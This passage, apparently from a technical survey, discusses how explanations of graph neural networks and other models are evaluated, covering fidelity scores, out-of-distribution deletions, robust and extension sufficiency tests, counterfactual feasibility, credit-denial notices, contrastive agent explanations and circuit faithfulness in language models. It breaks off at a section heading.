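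The number of edits only roughly measures how hard a change is to make. For the same mutagenic molecule, RCExplainer flipped the prediction by deleting one bond, while CF² deleted three and removed the whole nitro group. RCExplainer's explanation is smaller, but the chemists whom Kosan and colleagues consulted preferred CF²'s. A chemist can understand removing a complete group and consider doing it. If the group counted as one edit, the two explanations would be the same size.

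For **debugging a model**, the two tests are most useful when kept separate, because each pattern of results points to a different cause:

| Prediction when only the subgraph is kept | Prediction when the subgraph is removed | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Changes | The subgraph holds the main evidence |
| Same | Same | Other parts of the graph also support the prediction |
| Changes | Changes | The subgraph matters only together with other parts |
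| Changes | Same | The explainer has probably missed the evidence |

A developer who suspects that a model relies on an irrelevant pattern can look at the second row. If removing the pattern leaves the prediction unchanged, the model may also have learned a legitimate reason for the prediction, or a second irrelevant pattern. Running the explainer again on the remaining input helps to determine which it learned.

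Debugging also means explaining wrong predictions. Amara and colleagues found that explainers scored lower on these than on correct predictions, and only Saliency still explained the model well. Saliency also had the best trade-off between score and computing time, so it is a sensible first choice for going through many errors. Developers can then run a slower search for explanations that pass both tests on the few errors that look most revealing.

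## Checking that a good score means a good explanation

An explainer can score well on both size and sufficiency and still mislead. Evaluators compute these scores by running the model on graphs with parts removed, and the prediction can stay the same or change for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. The deletions may produce a graph the model can't handle, or many other sets of edges might score just as well.

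### When deletion does the damage

A factual test deletes everything outside the explanation. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that the accepted explanation in MUTAG, the nitro group, has only two edges, while the average molecule has about 20. A two-bond fragment is unlike anything the model saw in training (it is out of distribution), so the model's prediction for it may be arbitrary, but the usual fidelity scores depend on that prediction being meaningful.

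The way a model classifies very small fragments can lower some scores and raise others. Suppose it calls all of them non-mutagenic. A correct factual explanation of a mutagenic molecule then fails the sufficiency test, while almost any small fragment of a non-mutagenic molecule passes. A counterfactual explainer can also score well without finding the nitro group, because breaking a mutagenic molecule into small pieces flips the prediction.

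*GInX-Eval* (2023), which argues for in-distribution evaluation, found signs of the first problem on MUTAG. In the GNN's internal representation, the explanations of a toxic molecule were closer to the non-toxic molecules. The paper's rankings of explainers by faithfulness also varied between datasets, and the out-of-distribution problem made it impossible to tell whether the datasets themselves caused this.

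A good score may be misleading if predictions of one class stay the same at every explanation size while predictions of the other rarely do. To check, an evaluator can report scores for each class separately and run the model on random fragments of the same size as the explanations. If nearly all the fragments get the same label, that label depends little on which bonds the explainer chose.

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) tabulates the evaluation criteria in 19 earlier papers. Sixteen measured sufficiency, but only two took out-of-distribution inputs into account.

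A flip is a fact about the model, whatever caused it. That is enough for a developer looking for inputs that break the model, but not for a chemist who wants to know why the model classified a real molecule as it did.

### Milder deletions, repeated many times

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called robust fidelity, which deletes random selections of edges and averages the results. To measure sufficiency, it deletes some of the edges outside the explanation instead of all of them. For a molecule with 31 bonds and an explanation of five, the ordinary test gives the model only those five bonds. If the robust test deletes each of the other 26 with probability 0.3, the model receives about 23 bonds on average, which is much closer to a normal molecule. In experiments on artificial and real datasets, the robust scores agreed better with comparisons against known correct explanations than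 the ordinary scores did.

However, the milder robust test is easier to pass. Suppose the model's prediction depends on the three bonds that make up and attach a nitro group, and the explanation misses all three. It would always fail the ordinary test. In the robust test with a deletion rate of 0.3, all three bonds survive with probability $0.7^3$, so this worthless explanation keeps the prediction 34% of the time. At a deletion rate of 0.1, that rises to 73%. A random baseline is therefore even more important for a robust score than for an ordinary one.

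Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, put these tests into one framework. For an explanation $R$ of a graph $G$, they average over many altered graphs $G'$:

$$\text{Suf}(R) = \exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}[d(G, G')]\big), \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = 1 - \exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}[d(G, G')]\big)$$

Here $p_R$ generates graphs that keep the explanation and change the rest, $p_C$ generates graphs that keep the rest and change the explanation, and $d$ measures how much the model's output changes. The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of Suf and Nec. If $d$ is 1 when the label changes and 0 otherwise, an explanation that fails on every altered graph still has a Suf of 0.37, and the highest possible Nec is 0.63, so these scores are not shares of inputs.

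The score depends on how the evaluator alters the graphs. On a dataset called Motif2, the self-explaining model GSAT scored 84 for sufficiency and another model, LECI, scored 82 when the test only removed random edges. When the test could also swap in the surroundings from another graph, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so the change in ranking is weak evidence by itself. But Azzolin and colleagues also prove that, for some models and graphs, two ways of altering the graph can give scores at opposite ends of the scale. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of how the graphs were altered.

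Azzolin and colleagues also found that the common necessity scores can't detect when an explanation is padded with unimportant edges. Suppose only one edge in an explanation matters. If the test deletes each edge of the explanation with probability 0.3, it removes the important one in 30% of trials, whether the explanation has 5 edges or 15. If the test always deletes exactly three edges, it removes the important one in 60% of trials for the small explanation and 20% for the large one. They recommend deleting a fixed number of edges, based on the average graph size in the dataset. They tried both tests on GSAT's explanations, first with the top 30% of edges and then with the top 90%. The robust score, which comes from the first test, only rose from 18 to 21, while the fixed-number score fell from 54 to 34.

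Proszewska and Siddharth leave sparsity out of their framework because it can reward short explanations that omit critical features. This is a fair criticism of using sparsity alone, but an evaluation without sparsity needs a necessity score that detects superfluous features.

Perfect faithfulness isn't a sensible goal either. Some GNNs are injective, meaning they give different graphs different internal descriptions, so any deletion can shift the predicted probabilities slightly. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the only strictly faithful explanation of such a model's prediction is the entire graph, whatever the model has learned. A useful explanation has to give up some faithfulness to be smaller.

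### Noise in place of masking

Distribution shift can also affect the search for an explanation. GNNExplainer and similar methods multiply each message between nodes by a mask value. In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) show that this both removes information and weakens the messages. A mask value of 0.5 leaves a message with a quarter of its squared length, and the loss accumulates from layer to layer. They call this Scale Drift, and it occurs even when the mask is the known correct explanation, so finding better explanations would not fix it.

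NICE adds noise instead. For a message $\mathbf{m}$ and a gate $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the GNN receives

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,\mathbf{m} + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ has the same length as $\mathbf{m}$ but a random direction. The random direction makes the cross term average out to zero, so the expected squared length is $\rho\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2 + (1-\rho)\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2 = \lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2$. When the gate is 0, the message has lost its original direction but is as strong as before.

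The explainer learns which gates to open so that the original prediction stays probable and stable under the noise, while a penalty keeps most gates closed. It then moves the gates gradually from fully closed to their learned settings and scores each edge by its contribution along the way, much as Integrated Gradients does for features.

Across eight benchmarks, NICE improved average recall, the share of known correct edges it found, by 8.67% over the best earlier method. It improved AUC-ROC, which measures how well the scores rank correct edges above the others, by 7.57%. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the noise contributed. Luo and colleagues provide better evidence for the noise by applying the same correct explanation once with masking and once with noise. The noise kept message strength much closer to normal than masking did. But messages pointing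 in random directions are also unlike those in training, so NICE removes one source of distribution shift and may leave others.

### The smallest explanation can leave out the reasons

Even with realistic test inputs, the definition of a factual explanation would still have a weakness. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "trivial explanation" for the smallest subgraph that gets the same prediction as the whole graph. GNNX-BENCH defines a factual explanation the same way, so a perfect factual explainer would return trivial explanations.

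They prove that such explanations can have zero faithfulness. Suppose a model answers "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and the input is a triangle. Any one edge is enough for a "yes", so it is a trivial explanation. But the answer is still "yes" however that edge is altered, because the other two remain. The explanation's necessity is therefore zero, and so is the harmonic mean of necessity and sufficiency.

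Trivial explanations can also fail to distinguish between models. A second model answers "yes" only if every node has at least one edge. For the triangle, a single edge with its two end nodes is again enough. The two models have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree, so a reader can't tell from these explanations which rule a model follows.

When the second model outputs "no", the explanation can be wrong. In a graph of three nodes with one edge, the output is "no" because the third node is isolated, so a person would expect that node to be the explanation. But the test isolates any node by deleting everything else, so either of the connected nodes is an equally valid trivial explanation.

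Zero faithfulness isn't always a defect, though. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a model's rule is that the graph must contain a certain pattern, a trivial explanation of a "yes" guarantees the prediction, whichever of the graph's other edges are present. Many tasks in chemistry have roughly this form. In these cases, faithfulness is zero because the graph contains more evidence than the explanation does, as when a molecule has two nitro groups and the explanation includes only one. For the one-edge rule, an explanation has to contain every edge to have any necessity, and few readers would prefer such a large explanation.

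The guarantee doesn't extend to rules about every node or to negative predictions. If a model classifies a molecule as harmless because it found no suspicious pattern, no small part of the molecule can explain that prediction. A low necessity score can be acceptable for a positive prediction, but a tiny explanation of a negative prediction is suspect.

### Explanations that only encode the answer

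An explanation can even be unrelated to the model's reasons. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for self-explaining GNNs. In these models, an extractor selects a subgraph as the explanation, and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. The two are trained together.

In one example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node. The correct label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then return the violet node for a positive graph and the green node for a negative one. The classifier then only has to learn which colour stands for which label.

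This model is always right, and its explanations are as small as possible. Yet every graph contains both the green and the violet node, so neither can be the reason for a prediction. The extractor uses them to encode the prediction and leaves out the nodes that matter. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the best possible value of their training objectives this way.

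They then trained three designs to produce such explanations on purpose. Accuracy never fell by more than about two percentage points, and sometimes it rose. Since every planted explanation was bad, a good measure should reject as many as possible. The table gives the percentage each measure rejected, as a range over the three designs:

| Dataset | Planted explanation | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | EST |
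|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | Green or violet node | 12–32 | 0–11 | 15–27 | 48–49 |
| Handwritten digits | Background pixels | 65–93 | 99 | 38–58 | 100 |
| MUTAG | Uninformative atoms | 21–70 | 70–75 | 4–5 | 94–97 |
| Film reviews | Punctuation | 8–51 | 4–14 | 9–44 | 49–62 |

Robust fidelity did badly on the coloured nodes and the film reviews because it deletes only edges, while the models there relied on nodes. The last column is the researchers' own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the rest of the graph, and rejects the explanation if any of these additions changes the prediction. In the coloured-node example, removing only the red nodes can reverse the majority and expose the code. EST applies the strict definition of sufficiency, but only to deletions and only to a sample of 50 altered graphs per explanation.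 Where it rejected only about half of the explanations, a larger sample raised the share to as much as about 65%.

Such explanations also appeared without manipulation. In ordinary training with settings that encouraged small explanations, SMGNN classified about 99% of the coloured graphs correctly while highlighting green and violet nodes. On the digits, it highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. But on the film reviews, it highlighted emotional words, and EST rejected only 4% of its explanations.

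EST can be too strict, because some of its altered graphs may also be out of distribution. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because wrongly rejecting a good explanation is less dangerous than trusting a bad one. EST also can't detect when an explanation includes more than it needs. For the film reviews, GSAT returned the entire sentence as its explanation, and EST rejected none of these explanations, so EST still has to be used with a measure of explanation size.

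Explainers for GNNs that are already trained are less prone to this failure, because the GNN was not trained to read a code from the explanation. Evaluators can still use EST on these explainers to find explanations that fail when part of the graph is added back.

Too strong a size penalty can harm a self-explaining model. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* reports that SMGNN's accuracy on an artificial dataset fell from 95–97% to 81% at the strongest penalty. At that setting, even the scores of the truly important edges depended heavily on the scores of the edges around them. A quick test is to run the model on its own explanation and see which edge scores change. Edges that the model drops the second time are poor evidence for the prediction.

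### Retraining without the explanation

Kosan and colleagues removed each factual explanation from its graph, trained a new GNN on what was left, and compared its accuracy with that of the original GNN. Retraining reduces the out-of-distribution problem because the new model learns from graphs with parts missing. Its accuracy stayed close to the original's even without the highest-scoring edges. For SubgraphX on Mutagenicity, for example, the new model was 99% as accurate with ten edges removed, while always guessing the more common class would give only about 64%. Kosan and colleagues warn that their SubgraphX results come from few graphs.

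The new GNN is a different model, so the test doesn't establish their conclusion that the explainers hardly capture the real cause of the predictions. If the original model relied on nitro groups, a new one trained without them could learn other signs of mutagenicity, and most of the mutagenic molecules in this dataset contain no nitrobenzene structure. High accuracy after retraining shows that the data contain more than one way to predict the label. Checking whether the original model used the explanation requires a necessity test, which runs that same model on the residual graph.

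Retraining has a version of the code problem, because an explainer chooses edges based on the prediction, and that choice can reveal the label. When Kosan and colleagues trained a GNN only on SubgraphX's one-edge explanations of Mutagenicity, it was 11% more accurate than the original GNN was on whole molecules. One bond can't contain more information than the molecule it came from. The small sample may explain this result, but so could the choice of bond, if it revealed the class.

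In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) score explainers by training a new GNN with a penalty for relying on nodes outside the explanation. They then test it on graphs that differ from the training set, such as heavier molecules. The explainer's score is the percentage by which this GNN outperforms an ordinary one. The idea is that the true causes of a property should still predict it when other things change, whereas a high fidelity score shows only that an explanation matches the model. The study covers 11,200 trained models and eight explainers.

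This score suits a chemist who wants to learn about molecules, but it can give a low score to an explainer that accurately describes a bad model. If the original GNN relies on an accidental pattern in the data, an accurate explanation will point to that pattern, which is what an auditor would want, but a new model guided by the explanation will do poorly on different data.

### Different seeds, different edges

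Many explainers start from random numbers, so running one twice on the same model can give different explanations. Kosan and colleagues fixed the size at ten edges, ran each explainer with three random seeds, and measured the Jaccard similarity of the results, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either set. A similarity of 0.47 sounds like less than half, but it means that two sets of ten share about 6.4 edges. The table converts their averages in this way and adds the overlap one would expect between two random selections from a graph of average size:

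| Dataset | GNNExplainer | RCExplainer | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 8.9 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| MUTAG | 7.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 6.4 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| NCI1 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| Proteins | 4.4 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| IMDB-B | 3.1 | 8.4 | 1.0 |

GNNExplainer's high overlap between runs on AIDS is limited evidence of consistency, because ten edges make up most of an average molecule in that dataset. On IMDB-B, two runs agreed on only about three edges in ten.

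The sufficiency of GNNExplainer's explanations hardly changed between seeds, and Kosan and colleagues infer that several explanations of similar quality exist. We would expect this if the model had redundant evidence, as with a majority rule. Testing the edge sets from two seeds on the same graph can show whether the model or the explainer is responsible for the differences between them. If both sets preserve the prediction, the model has more than one sufficient set. If only one does, the explainer's search is unreliable. In either case, edges missing from a single run may still be relevant.

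Kosan and colleagues also compared explanations of different GNN architectures. With GNNExplainer on Mutagenicity, the similarity between explanations of different architectures was 0.42–0.43, hardly lower than the 0.46–0.47 between seeds on a single model. So most of the apparent difference between architectures could be random variation in the explainer. For RCExplainer, similarity fell from at least 0.71 between seeds to 0.46–0.56 between architectures, which is better evidence that the models rely on different bonds. Explanations should differ if the models do, so this drop isn't a fault in the explainer.

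### Counterfactual molecules that fall apart

A counterfactual can flip the prediction with one edit and still describe something that can't exist. Kosan and colleagues checked whether the edited molecules were still connected (in one piece), as nearly all real molecules are. If editing had made no difference, about 233 of RCExplainer's counterfactuals on the Mutagenicity dataset would have been connected, but only 70 were. For CF², about 207 were expected and none were connected. Both explainers also produced significantly fewer connected molecules than expected on AIDS. On MUTAG the differences were not significant, but the samples were very small.

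RCExplainer's result follows from its small edits. It usually deletes one bond, which splits the molecule unless the bond is part of a ring. This problem comes from the edits the explainer allows, and a score based on flips and edit counts can't detect it. The split also raises the out-of-distribution worry again, since the model may be reacting to a molecule in two pieces.

Connectedness is only a rough test of whether a change is feasible. Several chemists preferred CF²'s three-bond counterfactual to RCExplainer's one-bond version because CF² had removed the entire nitro group. But deleting the group's three bonds leaves a nitrogen and two oxygen atoms unattached, so the preferred counterfactual fails the test if these atoms still count as part of the graph. An evaluator should remove unattached atoms before applying the test. A counterfactual can also pass the test and still be infeasible,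 because an atom in a connected molecule can have more bonds than its valency allows. In the examples that Kosan and colleagues drew, CLEAR broke valency rules in both molecules and CF² in one.

The chemists' preference doesn't show which explanation describes the model better, because both deletions flipped the prediction. Kosan and colleagues report the preference as an informal finding about a single molecule, so it is a reason to ask users about explanations but isn't enough to rank the two methods.

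### A checklist for published comparisons

- **Baseline:** Does the paper include random explanations of the same size, and does it report each class separately?
- **Altered graphs:** What replaces the deleted parts, and does the score come from one altered graph or many?
- **Restored edges:** Do the factual explanations still hold when some of the deleted edges come back?
- **Padding:** Would adding irrelevant edges lower the score? If not, how large are the explanations?
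- **Model or data:** Do the results come from the original model or from a retrained one?
- **Seeds:** How much do repeated runs overlap, and does each run's explanation pass the test?
- **Feasibility:** How many of the counterfactuals could exist, and would a user count the edits in the same way?

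## The same measurements on text, tables and language models

Researchers also measure size, sufficiency and flips for explanations of models that take text, images or tables. These inputs have no edges to delete, so researchers in each field have to decide what removal means and how to measure size.

### Text: two scores, two rankings

An explanation of a text classifier is usually a set of words, called a rationale. ERASER, a benchmark from 2020, scores rationales by how much probability the model loses. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of the predicted class on the whole text, $x_R$ for the text reduced to the rationale, and $x_{\setminus R}$ for the text without it:

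$$\text{Sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_R), \qquad \text{Comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus R})$$

These are Fidelity− and Fidelity+ in their probability forms, computed for one text. A good rationale has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their invented model has four features, all present in the input, and each explanation names two of them. Rescaled so that the whole input has a probability of 1, the results are:

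| Explanation | Probability when kept alone | Sufficiency | Probability when removed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Sufficiency favours features 2 and 3, while comprehensiveness favours features 3 and 4. The disagreement can't come from size, because all the explanations have two features, or from features that count against the prediction, because adding a feature never lowers this model's output. If the model has two classes, the label versions of the scores wouldn't separate the first two explanations, because the predicted label changes both when either explanation is kept alone and when it is removed.

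The last row shows that top-k selection can pick a poor pair of features. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. An explainer that reported exactly these numbers would describe each individual removal correctly, yet its top two features, 1 and 2, are the worst pair in the table on both scores.

### Credit denials with a fixed number of reasons

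Lenders in the United States must give the principal reasons when they deny someone credit. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for writing denial notices. It compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among factors such as credit history. The notice then lists the $k$ factors with the largest shares. Since $k$ is fixed in advance, every notice lists the same number of factors, and the procedure determines only which ones.

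In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

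Applying both tests to every possible notice shows where the conflict comes from:

| Reasons named | Added risk from these alone | Risk removed by correcting them |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, one interacting factor | 3 | 7 |
| Inquiries, one interacting factor | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Both interacting factors | 4 | 4 |

The bank's notice is the best factual explanation, but two other kinds of notice would help the applicant more, partly because the bank's notice has a fixed length. If it could list three reasons, the procedure would add one of the interacting factors, and correcting all three would remove the entire 9.5.

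Shanklin and colleagues don't recommend ranking factors by what each correction would achieve alone, because two factors would both get no credit when either one alone is enough to trigger a penalty. They are more definite that the reference applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice is meant to show where the application fell short.

### Networks that output their own explanations

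Bassan, Eliav and Gur train a network to output a small sufficient set with each prediction, which avoids the search for one. The network gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network runs a second time with the other features altered. The training objective penalises wrong predictions, changed predictions on the second run, and large explanations.

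They compared these networks with three methods that explain ordinary networks: Anchors, SIS and a gradient-based search. For images, faithfulness is the share of predictions that survive when an attack alters each pixel outside the explanation by at most 0.12. Each cell gives the explanation's size as a share of the image, then its faithfulness:

| Method | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photos) | ImageNet (larger photos) |
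|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0%, 97.5% | 20.9%, 86.5% | 20.3%, 88.9% |
| SIS | 2.4%, 98.1% | 0.9%, 84.6% | 0.15%, 77.3% |
| Gradient search | 40.4%, 97.6% | 60.7%, 92.4% | 79.0%, 90.9% |
| Self-explaining network | 1.4%, 99.3% | 13.0%, 90.4% | 0.5%, 80.9% |

The self-explaining network dominates every other method on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it dominates only Anchors. On ImageNet, all four methods are Pareto-optimal. Training for explanations raised accuracy by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST and lowered it by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

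This test is mild because the rest of the image stays almost intact. On MNIST, explanations covering from 1% to 40% of the image scored within two points of each other, so the score may depend little on which pixels a method keeps. Scoring an empty explanation would test this. When Bassan and colleagues instead blacked out everything outside the explanation, the score for SIS fell from 98% to 46%, and the score for Anchors fell to 16%. A network trained for the blackout test kept 96.5% of its predictions, but its explanations needed 24% of the pixels and the network lost 1.3 points of accuracy.

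The text experiments used versions of the language model BERT and replaced the words outside the explanation with a mask symbol. On film reviews, the self-explaining network kept 98% of its predictions with 29% of the text, and SIS did equally well with 23%. The network's advantage was speed, at about a thousandth of a second per explanation instead of 15 seconds. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the network kept 96% of its predictions and SIS only 49%. But the network's explanations were three times as large (39% of the text against 13%), so its higher score could come from choosing better words or from keeping more of them. Accuracy fell by less than one point on both tasks.

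A self-explaining network cannot help an auditor explain a model already in use, because it is a different model. The network could also learn to encode its prediction in the explanation, as self-explaining GNNs can.

### Tables: a set of options instead of one answer

A row in a table might describe a loan applicant, and a counterfactual changes some of its values. Counting edits is less informative here than in a graph, because a small rise in income and a tenfold rise are both one edit. The P²CE method (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, *P2CE*, 2026) therefore measures the average change in the numerical features, the largest such change, and the number of features changed. It returns the counterfactuals that are Pareto-optimal on these three measures and lets the user choose among them.

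P²CE also requires every option to be plausible, so it rejects any counterfactual that an isolation forest flags as an outlier. An isolation forest is a model that detects unusual rows by how few random splits it takes to separate them from the rest. P²CE searches a grid of possible values and abandons a branch when every completion would be an outlier or when none seems able to reach the desired prediction. The check on predictions relies on approximate bounds, so the search can miss some good options.

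The researchers compared it with MAPOCAM, an earlier Pareto search without the plausibility requirement, and DiCE, which looks for a varied set of counterfactuals. They scored each set by its hypervolume, a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the set offers lower costs. These are the results for a neural network, with the share of outliers and the time taken:

| Dataset | MAPOCAM | P²CE | DiCE |
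|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.45, 14%, 50 s | 0.44, 5%, 9 s | 0.24, 20%, 0.2 s |
| Taiwan (card defaults) | 0.41, 11%, 119 s | 0.39, 1%, 0.8 s | 0.27, 93%, 0.3 s |
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.42, 58%, 6 s | 0.40, 11%, 2 s | 0.27, 87%, 0.2 s |

Improving plausibility reduced the hypervolume only slightly in these cases. The largest drop was on Adult with a model built from decision trees, where the hypervolume fell from 0.58 to 0.48 while outliers fell from 14% to 1%.

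One person in the Adult data works 30 hours a week, is unmarried and has no degree, and the network predicts a low income. MAPOCAM found five ways to change the prediction, but four were outliers, so filtering its results afterwards would have left one. P²CE applies the filter during the search and found three:

- get married and obtain a degree
- get married and work 52 hours a week
- get married, work 36 hours a week and make a capital gain of 7,520

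Two of DiCE's suggestions included working 97 hours a week. P²CE's options are more sensible, but all three require getting married. The outlier test checks whether people with the suggested profile exist, not whether the person asking can become one of them.

The published cost formulas also don't explain why all three options are on the list. Marriage and a degree are not numerical features, so the first option scores zero on both distance measures. It also changes no more features than the other two, so it should dominate them. The program probably treated yes-or-no features as numbers.

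### Agent programs: a shorter answer to a narrower question

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured explanation length for programs that use explicit beliefs and preferences to choose actions from a tree of goals. A full explanation answers "Why did you do X?" A contrastive explanation answers "Why did you do X instead of F?" and leaves out every reason that applies equally to both.

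In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, whose office also has coffee, was out.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The agent needs only two of these to explain why it didn't take a colleague's card: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it.

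Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees and compared the lengths of the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid alternative. Once the full explanations had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant.

This saving isn't comparable to the saving from a smaller edge mask that keeps the same prediction. The two-part answer doesn't explain why the agent wanted kitchen coffee, because that preference is a premise of the question. It also isn't a counterfactual explanation, since it doesn't include a change that would have made the agent act differently. There is no trained model to run a sufficiency test on, because the reasons come directly from the agent's program.

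Winikoff also surveyed 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. Respondents preferred the contrastive explanation in two of six scenarios, preferred the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more, with median ratings of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 for full explanations. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people given no explanation, and in two scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

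A contrastive explanation can also leave out what someone wants to know if it assumes the wrong alternative. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula, because the assumed alternative was tossing the pancake. Someone who wanted to know why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed the full explanation, which included the fact that the first side was done.

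### Language models: keeping and removing a circuit

Researchers often want to know which internal parts of a language model perform a task. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and the connections between them. Keeping only the circuit tests whether it is sufficient for the task, and removing it tests whether it is necessary.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark of methods for finding circuits, use tasks such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They keep the circuit's signals and replace all others with signals from a similar sentence, often one with a different answer. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the original answer over the other sentence's answer. The faithfulness of circuit $C$ in model $N$ is

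$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the preference, and 1 means that it matches the full model. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer.

Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and judge methods on faithfulness and size together. One of their summary scores, CMD, is the area between the faithfulness curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best. Here are some of the results for the name task and for difficult school science questions:

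| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact effect of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow |
| EAP (gradient estimate for each edge) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (estimate averaged over several steps) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| NAP-IG (whole components) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

EAP-IG, which borrows from Integrated Gradients, did best overall. Circuits made of whole components did badly because each component brings in all its outgoing edges. Measuring each edge's effect exactly didn't guarantee a good circuit, possibly because the method ran on fewer examples, but also because edges act together. GNN explainers that give each edge a single score also fail to capture how edges act together.

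CMD gives little weight to small circuits. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the size range, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing at those sizes and everything at larger ones would score about 0.01, which is close to perfect.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) shows how much a summary score can mislead. It compares a standard model with one trained to resist adversarial inputs, again on the name task. The standard model scored better on area under the curve, 0.87 to 0.60, and needed fewer edges to reach 70% faithfulness. But it needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%, while the robust model needed 1,000 and 2,000.

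Some circuits are much smaller. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that grade other models' answers. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, a circuit of at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the grading signal, and in one case five edges were enough. These figures are medians over inputs, so a circuit can score well on this measure and still fail on many individual answers.

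### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the search in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 when everything outside it was frozen at its average value. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

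The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the correct quotation mark. One of its neurons detects an opening quote and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing a circuit severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits passed both tests.

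One circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The best evidence for this circuit came from a prediction about new inputs. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, which keep-and-remove scores alone would not have revealed. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too.

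These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to work for the most capable systems. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, unlike those of ordinary models.

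### Where the parallel with input explanations fails

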